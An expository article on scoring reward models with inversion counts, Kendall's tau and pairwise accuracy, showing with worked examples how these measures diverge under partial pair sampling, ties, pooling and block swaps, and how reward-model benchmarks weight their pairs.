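# Inversion counts and pairwise accuracy as scores for reward models

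## What do the inversion number and pairwise accuracy count?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Companies that build language models use these scores to train the models and to choose between finished answers, since people cannot grade every text by hand. The usual way to check a reward model is to compare its ranking of responses with people's ranking. The inversion number counts the pairs of responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, a standard coefficient for comparing two rankings, is based on this count. Pairwise accuracy is the share of tested pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Under some simple conditions, each measure is a rescaling of the other.

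### Where the scores come from

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The usual training objective also subtracts a penalty when the policy moves far from the starting model, because an imperfect reward model gives high scores to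 some bad responses and training tends to make those responses more likely.

The human judgements usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred the longer answer.

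A preference pair has a winner but no grades, so it takes a statistical assumption to get from pairs to scores. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response i to response j depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels that people gave as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the data don't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another.

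Developers can also use a reward model without further training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the one with 0.7. Only the order of the scores affects this choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, which neither the inversion number nor pairwise accuracy takes into account. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy depends on how a reward model ranks responses, not on how far apart the scores are.

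Checking an order also requires a true order to compare it with. Theorists assume a ground-truth reward, an unknown function that captures what people want. Nobody can query this function, so experimenters often use a second reward model in its place, as Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.

### From inversions to accuracy

Suppose a reward model ranks n responses to one prompt, and the true order is known, with no ties. An inversion is a pair of responses that the model puts in the opposite order to the true one. The inversion number, Inv, also called the Kendall tau distance, is the number of inversions. It ranges from 0 for a perfect ranking to n(n−1)/2, the total number of pairs, for a ranking that is exactly backwards. Inv also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn the model's ranking into the true one.

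Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient for comparing two rankings of the same objects. It takes the number of correctly ordered pairs, C, subtracts the inversions, and divides by the number of pairs:

tau = (C − Inv) / (n(n−1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A tau of 0 means that as many pairs are wrong as right.

Pairwise accuracy, A, is the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by the number of pairs tested. Suppose the test covers all n(n−1)/2 pairs. Without ties every pair is either right or inverted, so C = n(n−1)/2 − Inv, and dividing by the number of pairs gives

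A = 1 − Inv / (n(n−1)/2)

The inverted share is then 1 − A. Tau is the correct share minus the inverted share:

tau = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, go through this derivation for machine translation, where researchers score the programs that grade translations. The organisers of the field's yearly competition adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. Thompson and colleagues note that the work usually credited with the measure doesn't mention its relation to Kendall's tau, although the competition already used tau. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compare small language models, each trained on one of 25 text collections, with large models trained on the same collections. They measure "decision accuracy", the share of the 300 pairs of collections in which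 the same collection gives the better model at both sizes, and note that it is Kendall's tau up to a scale and a shift.

For example, five responses have the true order V, W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the reward model ranks them W, V, Y, X, Z. The model reverses two of the ten pairs, V–W and X–Y, and orders the other eight correctly. So Inv = 2, A = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and tau = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

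That 0.6 means 80% of the pairs are right, though it is easy to misread as "60% right". Differences are also twice as large in tau as in A, so a reward model that improves from A = 0.80 to A = 0.85 seems to make twice the progress when the scores are reported as tau = 0.60 and tau = 0.70. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, recommend reporting accuracy partly because a share of correct pairs is easier to interpret.

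Neither number indicates where the mistakes are. Of the 120 possible orders of five responses, nine have exactly two inversions, and all nine have A = 0.8. Best-of-five selection returns the truly best response under five of these orders, the second-best under three, and the third-best under one.

### Lists of different length

Interpreting a raw inversion count requires knowing the length of the list. Twenty inversions mean an accuracy of 0.56 among ten responses (45 pairs), which is hardly better than guessing, but 0.996 among a hundred (4,950 pairs). Five responses form only 10 pairs, so they can't have twenty inversions. The count expected from guessing also depends on length. In a random order each pair is as likely to be wrong as right, so the average count is half the maximum, or 5 inversions for five items and 2,475 for a hundred. Dividing the count by the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2,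 corrects for length, so a random order averages A = 0.5 and tau = 0 for a list of any length.

Even after dividing by the number of pairs, a score from a short list is less informative than one from a long list. Kendall's paper also gave the distribution of tau over all possible rankings, so that users could judge whether a value might be due to chance. For five items, 14 of the 120 orders have two inversions or fewer, so a reward model that assigned scores at random would reach tau = 0.6 or better on about 12% of prompts with five responses. The standard deviation of tau under random ordering is about 0.41 for five items and about 0.07 for a hundred. One prompt with five responses is therefore very weak evidence, and evaluators need many prompts.

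Short lists also give coarse scores. With n items, A can take only n(n−1)/2 + 1 different values, which is 11 for five responses. Thompson and colleagues show this with data from the 2022 competition for English-to-German translation, where 14 translation systems gave 91 pairs. The 21 automatic metrics they tested had accuracies between 0.626 and 0.813, or between 34 and 17 inversions. They had only 11 distinct accuracies among them, and five metrics shared the same one. Switching from accuracy to tau would not have separated any of the tied metrics.

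Checking every pair among 10,000 items takes almost 50 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, gets the same count in about n log n steps, or roughly 130,000 here. It starts with the reward model's ranks, listed in the items' true order, which are 2 1 4 3 5 in the example above. It splits this list into two halves, sorts each half by the same procedure, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Whenever that number comes from the right half, it forms one inversion with each number remaining in the left half.

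In the example, the halves are 2 1 and 4 3 5. Sorting the left half moves the 1 ahead of the 2, and sorting the right half moves the 3 ahead of the 4, which makes two inversions. Merging 1 2 with 3 4 5 moves no item ahead of a larger one, so the total stays at two. Cutting n items down to single ones takes about log₂ n rounds of halving, and each round of merging handles every item once, so the number of steps grows as n log n. This efficiency matters when someone ranks thousands of items in one list, but not for a prompt with five responses.

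### When the two measures come apart

The identity tau = 2A − 1 holds only if both measures cover all pairs of the same list, every pair has equal weight, and there are no ties. An evaluation that covers several lists must also combine them the same way for both measures. Evaluations of reward models frequently break these conditions, often without comment.

The most common departure is to test only some of the pairs. In the example with five responses, the four pairs of neighbours in the true order are V–W, X–Y, W–X and Y–Z. The reward model gets two of them right, so its accuracy on neighbours is 0.5. For the same ranking, accuracy is 1.0 on the six remaining pairs and 0.8 over all ten. A block swap, in which two blocks change places while the order inside each stays right, has the opposite effect, with higher accuracy on neighbours than on the other pairs. Razin and colleagues define accuracy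 relative to a distribution over pairs of responses. An evaluation's pair distribution is the rule used to pick its pairs, whether or not that rule is written down.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on a reward model that scores camera observations of a task, reports both accuracy and tau but computes them on different pairs. Its accuracy covers pairs of observations that may come from separate attempts at the task, while its tau covers only pairs from within one attempt, where rewards tend to be closer together. The paper rightly treats tau as the harder test, but the difficulty comes from the choice of pairs, not the formula. Converting this tau with (tau + 1)/2 therefore gives the accuracy on pairs within an attempt, which differs from the accuracy the paper reports. The text also describes tau as considering only consecutive pairs, although the printed formula sums over every pair in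 the attempt.

Unequal weights have a similar effect. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from comparisons by unreliable workers, lists tau, accuracy and a weighted accuracy in which each pair counts in proportion to its quality gap, the difference between the two true scores. Suppose the five responses have true scores of 10, 9, 6, 5 and 1. The ten gaps add up to 44, the two inverted pairs have gaps of 1 each, and the weighted accuracy is 42/44, or 0.95. With true scores of 10, 6, 5, 1 and 0, the gaps add up to 50, the inverted pairs have gaps of 4 each, and the weighted accuracy is 42/50, or 0.84. Plain accuracy is 0.8 in both cases because the order and the mistakes are the same. The paper gives this dependence on the distribution of scores as the drawback of weighting.

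The derivation assumed that every pair is either right or inverted, which isn't true when scores tie. Suppose a reward model orders nine of ten pairs correctly and gives equal scores to the two responses in the tenth. If the tie counts as a miss, A = 0.9 and 2A − 1 = 0.8, but Kendall's formula gives (9 − 0)/10 = 0.9. Thompson and colleagues could set ties aside because they compare averages over whole test sets, which are almost never equal. Scores for single responses tie far more often, and statisticians have several variants of tau that handle ties.

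That leaves the averaging of lists with different lengths, which is a routine situation because datasets often hold more responses for some prompts than for others. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, used rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, which means anything from 6 to 36 pairs. Take one prompt of each size:

| | Responses | Pairs | Inversions | A | tau |
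|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Prompt 2 | 9 | 36 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Both prompts, pairs pooled | – | 42 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Both prompts, averaged | – | – | – | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The identity holds within each row. It fails when accuracy is taken from the pooled row and tau from the averaged one, which puts an accuracy of 0.86 beside a tau of 0.28. The reward model looks good by the first figure and poor by the second. In the pooled row, the prompt with nine responses supplies 36 of the 42 pairs, so the model's failure on the short list has little effect on the scores.

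Pooling pairs across prompts is fine for estimating how often the reward model ranks a randomly drawn pair from the dataset correctly. For best-of-n selection, computing accuracy for each prompt and then averaging seems better, since a user gets one answer per prompt, however many responses the evaluators collected. Razin and colleagues average this way. Unequal response counts also matter in training, according to Lambert, because prompts with more responses would dominate the reward model's updates. InstructGPT's developers averaged the pairs within each prompt to prevent this.

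Some evaluators put the responses to all prompts into one list before they compute tau. Deutsch and colleagues call this "no-grouping". The alternatives are to group by item (here, by prompt) or by the system that produced the text. The translation competition mostly grouped by item, switched to no-grouping in 2021, and used all three in 2022. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sorts its measures into the same three kinds. For the two prompts in the table, a single list of 13 responses has 78 pairs, and 36 of those compare a response to one prompt with a response to the other. Preference pairs for training contain no such comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine the offset between the scores for two prompts, so a reward model could order the responses to each prompt perfectly and still get many of those 36 pairs wrong.

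## Can neighbouring comparisons be right while the whole order is wrong?

They can, and one wrong pair of neighbours is enough. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses, numbered from 1 (the best) to 100 (the worst). The reward model puts responses 51 to 100 first and responses 1 to 50 after them, and makes no mistake inside either half. This is a block swap with two equal blocks. It could happen if, say, the worse half were all long answers and the model gave every long answer a large bonus. The model's ranks, listed in the true order of the responses, are

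51 52 53 … 100 1 2 3 … 50

Suppose a reward model scores 100 responses, numbered from best to worst. It orders each half correctly but ranks all of responses 51 to 100 above all of responses 1 to 50. Of the 99 pairs of neighbours in the true order, it gets only one wrong, preferring response 51 to response 50, so its neighbour accuracy is 98/99, or 0.990. But there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 inversions among all 4,950 pairs. Accuracy over all pairs (A) is therefore 2,450/4,950, or 0.495, and tau (2A − 1) is −0.01, about what random scores would achieve. Best-of-100 selection would return the 51st-best response.

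Now take a reward model that swaps every odd-numbered response with the one after it:

2 1 4 3 6 5 … 100 99

Fifty of the 99 neighbouring pairs are wrong, so neighbour accuracy is 49/99, or 0.495. All the remaining pairs are right, so with 50 inversions, accuracy over all pairs is 0.990 and tau is 0.98. Best-of-100 selection would return the second-best response, so little would be lost.

The two lists have the same pair of accuracies with the roles exchanged, and this is no accident of the number 100. For any even n, swapping the halves gives one wrong neighbouring pair and n²/4 inversions, while swapping neighbours gives n/2 of each:

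| | Neighbour accuracy | Accuracy over all pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves swapped | (n−2)/(n−1) | (n−2)/(2(n−1)) | −1/(n−1) |
| Neighbours swapped | (n−2)/(2(n−1)) | (n−2)/(n−1) | (n−3)/(n−1) |

The gap between neighbouring-pair accuracy and all-pairs accuracy grows with the length of the list. With four responses, the two accuracies are 0.67 and 0.33, and with a thousand they are 0.999 and just under 0.5. A block swap is therefore easier to detect from neighbouring pairs when a reward model ranks only a handful of responses per prompt.

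### How little the neighbours determine

If a reward model orders every neighbouring pair correctly, the whole order is correct. Scores are numbers, so if response 1 scores above 2, 2 above 3 and so on down the list, every response outscores all the later ones. But a few wrong neighbouring pairs can be enough to put almost all pairs in the list in the wrong order.

Suppose k neighbouring pairs are wrong. Cutting the list at those places leaves k + 1 runs, and inside each run all pairs are right. The neighbours give no information about pairs from different runs, apart from the ones at the cuts. In the worst case, all of those pairs are wrong. If the runs have lengths n₁, n₂ and so on, the number of pairs from different runs is

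(n² − (n₁² + n₂² + …)) / 2

This is largest when the runs are equally long, so that each has n/(k+1) items and the squares add up to n²/(k+1). At the other end, each wrong neighbouring pair is itself an inversion, so there are at least k. The total can be exactly k as long as the wrong pairs have no items in common, which requires k to be at most n/2. (In the ranks 3 2 1, two wrong neighbouring pairs share an item and force a third inversion.) For k up to n/2, then,

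k ≤ Inv ≤ (k/(k+1)) × n²/2

and the upper limit is exact whenever k + 1 divides n. For 100 responses:

| Wrong neighbouring pairs | Neighbour accuracy | Most inversions | Lowest accuracy over all pairs | Highest accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 2,500 | 0.495 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 3,750 | 0.242 | 0.9994 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 4,500 | 0.091 | 0.9982 |

The lowest value in the last row comes from a reward model that ranks 100 responses as ten blocks of ten, with the right order inside each block but the blocks in reverse. It gets 91% of neighbouring pairs right but 91% of all pairs wrong. As a rule of thumb, if k neighbouring pairs are wrong, we can be sure only that about one in k + 1 of all pairs is right.

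The all-pairs score doesn't determine how many neighbouring pairs are wrong either, though the possible range is narrower in this example. Fifty inversions can mean fifty wrong neighbouring pairs, as in the list of swapped neighbours, or only one, if the model puts the best response in 51st place and orders the rest correctly. Both rankings have an all-pairs accuracy of 0.990.

The score can also depend on whether the test takes neighbours from the model's ranking or from the true order. The two lists above score the same under both methods, but suppose the model puts all the odd-numbered responses first and the even-numbered ones after them, with each group in the right order. Of the 99 pairs that are adjacent in the model's ranking, only one is wrong, so an evaluator who picks close calls by the model's scores would report an accuracy of 0.990. Of the 99 pairs that are adjacent in the true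 order, 49 are wrong, so an evaluator who picks close calls by true quality would report 0.505. Accuracy over all pairs is 0.753.

*Robust and adaptive search* (Disser and Kratsch, 2017) shows how much less a neighbour count helps than an inversion count when someone is looking for one file in a register of n files that used to be in order. If the register has at most k inversions, the searcher needs about log₂(n/k) looks plus a small multiple of k. If the searcher knows only that at most k neighbouring pairs are wrong, the number rises to about √(8nk). With a million files and k = 1, that is about two dozen looks in the first case and about 2,800 in the second. The second figure assumes that the wanted file is in its correct place. Without that assumption, the searcher may have to go through the whole register.

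Their paper also shows that a single swap of two blocks creates at most two wrong neighbouring pairs, however large the blocks are. If other items lie between the blocks, there is one wrong pair at each end of those items. If the blocks touch, as the two halves do, the only wrong pair is where they meet.

### Other ways to count disorder

Computer scientists met the same problem when they designed sorting programs that save time on lists already partly in order. They needed a number for how much order a list has, and different authors proposed different numbers. In 1985 Heikki Mannila set out five conditions for a "measure of presortedness", which *TSB001 amp a new measure of presortedness* (2025) goes through one by one:

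- A sorted list scores zero.
- Only the relative order of the items matters.
- Deleting items never raises the score.
- If everything in one list belongs before everything in another, joining them gives at most the sum of their scores.
- Putting one new item at the front adds at most the length of the old list.

The inversion number meets all five conditions, but so does the number of wrong neighbouring pairs, so an evaluator can't use the conditions to choose between them. The share of inverted pairs, which is 1 − A, fails the third. In the ranks 2 1 3 4, one pair in six is wrong, but if the last two items are deleted, the only remaining pair is wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall because the evaluator dropped some easy items, even though the reward model and its mistakes stayed the same.

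Rotenberg and Rutschmann (2026), in *Adaptive Sorting, also in the BST Model*, collect more than two dozen such measures. Several of them treat the two lists of 100 very differently, and others can't tell them apart:

| Measure | Halves swapped | Neighbours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Inversions | 2,500 | 50 |
| Runs in ascending order | 2 | 51 |
| Furthest any item is from its place | 50 | 1 |
| Items not in their place | 100 | 100 |
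| Fewest exchanges of any two items that sort the list | 50 | 50 |
| Fewest deletions that leave a sorted list | 50 | 50 |

The last row is the length of the list minus the length of its longest correctly ordered subsequence, which is the largest set of items, not necessarily adjacent, that the model puts in the right order. With the halves swapped, either half is such a subsequence. With the neighbours swapped, we can form one by taking one item from each pair. Both subsequences have n/2 items, so the last row is n/2 in both cases.

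*Inversions and Longest Increasing Subsequence for k-Card-Minimum Random Permutations* (2014) helps explain why the subsequence measure and the inversion number disagree. Both count the moves needed to sort the list, but they allow different moves. For the inversion number, a move exchanges two neighbours, so an item that is 50 places off needs at least 50 moves. For the subsequence measure, a move takes an item out and puts it back anywhere, so one move can return an item to its place from any distance.

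Whether to count inversions or runs depends on what the list is for. *Quick(er)sort and optimal adaptivity* (2025) criticises inversion counts for missing the natural order in a list made of large sorted blocks. That criticism is fair for sorting, because a program built around ascending runs only has to merge the two halves, which takes a number of steps proportional to n, whereas the usual guarantee based on inversions promises no real saving on this list. For the list with swapped neighbours, the guarantee based on inversions is the better one. Someone who uses a reward model to pick answers has no use for the order inside the halves if the worse half comes first. For that purpose, 2,500 inversions is a fair description of the damage, and knowing that the list has two sorted runs mainly helps in finding the cause.

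### Comparisons that catch both errors

In practice evaluators test only a sample of pairs, which makes the problem worse. In the list with its halves swapped, a random neighbouring pair has a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong. The chance is the same for a pair drawn at random from all 4,950 in the list with its neighbours swapped. In either case an evaluator has to draw 69 pairs for an even chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the evaluator instead drew from all pairs in the first list, or from neighbouring pairs in the second, more than half of the pairs drawn would be wrong on average.

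In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) studied this as a problem of checking software. A spot-checker reads only a small part of a program's output and should still reject an output that is far from correct. For a sorting program, they considered the two obvious tests, comparing random neighbours and comparing random pairs, and pointed out that badly ordered lists can pass either one. They wrote that the distribution from which the pairs are chosen is "crucial to the correctness of the checker".

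Rubinfeld and Tam (2024), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms*, work out how large a sample the obvious tests need for a list of n items. If the list is made of two sorted pieces, the number of neighbouring pairs a tester must sample grows in proportion to n. If neighbours have been swapped, a tester who picks random items and compares every pair among them needs about √n items. This sample can be small because the number of pairs grows with the square of its size. A thousand items drawn from a million give 499,500 pairs, of which on average about 0.5 are swapped neighbours.

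The procedure of Ergün and colleagues does much better by comparing items at many distances. It picks an item at random and compares it with random items from windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 places and so on, on each side, up to the ends of the list. If it picks the 40th item in the list with the halves swapped, the windows of up to 8 places on the right lie inside the same half and contain no error. The window of 16 places contains 6 items that are in the wrong order relative to the 40th, and the window of 32 places contains 22. In the list with neighbours swapped, a window of one place contains the error whichever item the procedure picks.

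The tester always passes a sorted list. It fails a list with a probability of at least 3/4 if the longest correctly ordered subsequence has fewer than (1 − ε)n of the n items, where ε is the allowed share of misplaced items. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to (log n)/ε. In the proof, an item is "heavy" if it is in the right order with a large majority of the items in each of its windows. For any two heavy items, these majorities overlap, so some item between them is in the right order with both. The two heavy items must therefore be in the right order with each other. This means that the heavy items form a correctly ordered subsequence, and a list with too few of them is likely to fail.

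An alternative test uses binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. The tester picks a random item and searches for its value as if the list were sorted. Swapping the halves of a sorted list of eight items gives 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4. A search for 3 checks the fourth place, finds 8, and discards the right half, which contains the 3. Searches for 1, 2 and 4 fail in the same way. Swapping neighbouring pairs instead gives 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7, where searches for 2, 4, 6 and 7 fail. In both lists, a search for one random item has an even chance of detecting the error. The test detects both kinds of error because it compares the item with others at distances that shrink by about half at each step.

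Ergün and colleagues also proved that no test based on comparisons can get by with much fewer than log n of them. Their argument sorts a tester's comparisons into groups by distance, with each group covering distances up to twice those of the one before. There are about log n groups, so a tester who makes too few comparisons neglects some range of distances. One can then build a list whose errors fall almost entirely in that range. A small example with 27 items is

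7 8 9 4 5 6 1 2 3 16 17 18 13 14 15 10 11 12 25 26 27 22 23 24 19 20 21

Here accuracy is 0.77 on neighbours, 0.25 on items three places apart, and 1.0 on items nine or more places apart. With blocks of a hundred items instead of three, fewer than 1% of neighbouring pairs would be wrong, and a tester who compared only neighbours and very distant items would find almost no errors.

The guarantee on the longest correctly ordered subsequence also puts a lower bound on pairwise accuracy. If deleting a share ε of the items leaves a sorted list, then every pair among the remaining items is in the right order, and those pairs make up about (1 − ε)² of the total. Deleting 5 items out of 100 leaves 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs, so accuracy is at least 0.90. High pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee a long correctly ordered subsequence, since the list with swapped neighbours has an accuracy of 0.99 but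 its longest such subsequence contains only half the items.

### Accuracy at each distance

A spot-checker returns a pass or a fail. Everyone already expects a reward model to make mistakes, so a more useful result is the accuracy at each distance in the true order. For swapped halves the curve has a simple formula. A list of n items has n − d pairs that are d places apart. A pair is wrong if it straddles the middle, and for d up to n/2 exactly d pairs do. Hence

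accuracy at distance d = 1 − d/(n − d) for d ≤ n/2, and 0 for larger d

The curve starts near 1, passes 0.5 at a distance of n/3, and reaches zero at n/2, from where every pair straddles the middle.

Random error has the opposite effect, misordering close pairs more often than distant ones. Suppose a reward model places each of 100 responses at its true position plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 places. The difference between two errors then has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28.3 places, which is enough to often reverse a true difference of one place but rarely one of 75. The chance of ordering a pair correctly is Φ(d/28.3), where d is the true difference in places and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so it rises with d.

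The table adds a fourth ranking, in which the model puts the ten worst responses first and orders everything else correctly. This is also a block swap, with blocks of 90 and 10, and it has 900 inversions.

| Distance | Halves swapped | Neighbours swapped | Ten worst put first | Random error (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
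| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All pairs | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The last two columns have the same accuracy over all pairs, and so the same tau of about 0.64, but the two reward models need different repairs. The one with random error misorders responses of similar quality, and averaging several independent scores would help it. The other has a systematic fault that makes it score some of the worst responses above the best, which averaging would not fix. Neighbour accuracy is misleading if read as a grade, because it is much higher for the more dangerous model.

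Noise alone should produce a rising curve, because large differences are easier to see through it than small ones, so a falling curve needs another explanation. A real reward model probably has both kinds of error, in which case its curve would rise over short distances, where noise dominates, and fall over long ones if a misplaced block is large enough.

The method needs a true order, or at least a measure of how far apart two responses are, and a bare preference pair provides neither. It also has few distant pairs to work with. A list of 100 responses has 99 pairs at distance 1, 25 at distance 75 and only one at distance 99, so the far end of the curve is unreliable unless the evaluator combines many lists or groups the distances into broad bands.

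### A curve that falls in practice

*Rewarding DINO* includes a curve of this kind for a real reward model. The model takes two camera images of a robot and a written goal, such as opening a door, and returns a score for how well the task is going. The ground-truth reward comes from a simulator that tracks every object's position, so the researchers could calculate the exact reward gap between any two moments. They grouped pairs of observations by this gap, measured as a fraction of the reward range, and left out pairs with gaps below 0.01.

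Accuracy exceeds 80% for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7. It drops beyond 0.7, although these should be the easiest pairs. The paper attributes this drop to how the researchers collected the data. An expert program controlled the robot until the task was solved, then a program making random movements took over. Just after that, the robot may drop the object or undo its work. The reward collapses while the picture hardly changes, and the reward model can't detect exactly when an object slips from the gripper.

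This explanation fits the "ten worst put first" column. Some states with a low true reward look like success, so the model scores them near the top and, as a result, mostly misorders pairs with a large gap. The explanation is plausible, but other faults could produce the same drop in the curve. One could test it directly by recalculating the curve without the moments after the first success and checking whether the drop disappears. The published accuracies are somewhat inflated because they use the best camera setup and the best wording of the goal for each task.

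The paper's text describes tau as a measure of consecutive pairs, but its formula covers all pairs. If a model ranks 100 moments correctly except that the first and second halves are swapped, a tau computed only on consecutive pairs would be (98 − 1)/99, or 0.98, while the formula gives −0.01. Consecutive moments in most of these tasks are 1/80 of a second apart, so a score based only on them would mainly test whether the model can detect tiny movements. The score could be high even if the model rates the whole second half of an attempt too low.

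For a new task, closing a drawer, the paper reports that accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51 while tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47. If both were computed on the same pairs, with no ties, an accuracy of 0.51 would mean a tau of 0.02. Ties explain part of the discrepancy, because the true reward for this task is nearly all-or-nothing and the paper's version of tau adjusts for equal values. The two figures also cover different pairs, and only accuracy requires the model to score separate attempts on a common scale.

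## Which pairs do reward-model benchmarks compare?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which researchers can compare many reward models. Most reward-model benchmarks report a single accuracy, which is a weighted average of the model's accuracies at different quality gaps. Let w(g) be the share of the benchmark's pairs that have quality gap g, and let a(g) be the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. Then

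A = Σ w(g) × a(g)

where the weights add up to 1. The accuracies a(g) depend on the reward model, but the weights depend on whoever built the benchmark. Even a test of all pairs has weights. In a list of 100 responses, about half of the 4,950 pairs are at most 29 places apart.

Different weights can change which reward model looks better. The last section had two reward models with the same accuracy, 0.82, over all pairs of 100 responses. One put the ten worst responses first, and the other made random errors. Suppose that two benchmarks use only pairs that are 10 or 50 places apart, in different proportions:

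| Reward model | Accuracy at distance 10 | Accuracy at distance 50 | Benchmark with 80% close pairs | Benchmark with 20% close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worst put first | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Random error | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The model that ranks the ten worst responses first scores 17 points higher than the other model on one benchmark and 8 points lower on the other. The two models would score the same if about 39% of the pairs were close. The order can reverse like this only if the models' accuracy curves cross, because a model that is at least as accurate as the other at every gap will score at least as high however the gaps are weighted.

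The same formula works if we sort pairs by something other than the gap, and the curves of real reward models do cross. RM-Bench (2024) tests whether style distracts a reward model from content. Each prompt has three right and three wrong responses, which *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes as concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. A pair is easy if the right response has the richer style and hard if the wrong one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% of easy pairs right and 42.1% of hard ones, while Nemotron-340B-Reward gets 81.0% and 56.1%. RM-Bench weights easy, normal and hard pairs equally, which puts Nemotron ahead by two percentage points. If the weight of hard pairs fell from a third to a fifth and the difference went to easy pairs, Skywork would lead by one point.

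Real accuracies also vary with the quality gap. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open language models, found that its reward models did best when annotators had called one response "significantly better", and got worse as the responses became more alike. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same for reward models that grade recorded speech. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on training language models through pairwise contests, sorted 675 pairs by quality gap and found accuracies of 55.1%, 63.5%, 64.4% and 56.2% at gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since 43% of the pairs had a gap of 1, the overall accuracy comes to 59.5%. It would have been 64% with only the pairs at gaps of 2 and 3. The drop at a gap of 4 may be chance, since only 53 pairs had that gap.

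The Llama 2 report argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving a chat model. If so, a benchmark should give more weight to pairs that differ widely in quality. But a developer who picks among several good answers from one strong model needs accuracy on pairs that are close in quality, so the right weights depend on how the reward model will be used.

### One pair per prompt

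RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model passes a prompt if it scores the chosen response higher, so random scoring would average 50%. *RightDiff* still used RewardBench in November 2026.

The pairs come from sources including chat evaluations, working and faulty versions of the same code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. The responses have no grades, so the quality gap within each pair is unknown. Frick, Li and colleagues object in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that benchmark builders often make rejected responses by altering a good one or by changing the prompt to force a mistake. When a reward model is used to train a policy, it scores mistakes that the policy makes on its own, which may be harder to spot.

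Whether such a benchmark detects a block swap depends on those unknown gaps. The reward model from the last section ranks the whole worse half above the better half. It would score 0% if each pair matched a response from the better half with one from the worse half, and 100% if both responses always came from the same half. With one ungraded pair per prompt, readers can't tell from the score which case is closer to the truth.

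Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) partly to get more natural pairs. One of its two datasets holds 16,038 votes cast by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The answers come from 20 popular models. Frick and colleagues chose strong models because they expected the answers to be hard to tell apart, so narrow gaps are probably common, but again nobody measured them. With ties excluded, random guessing would score 50%. In the 2024 results, the best dedicated reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes and a panel of language models with 68.6%. Even an ideal reward model could not agree with every vote, because users' tastes differ.

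### Right answers against wrong ones

PPE's other dataset has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and a program marked each response right or wrong. The builders dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. They then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. This gives about 12,800 pairs, on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

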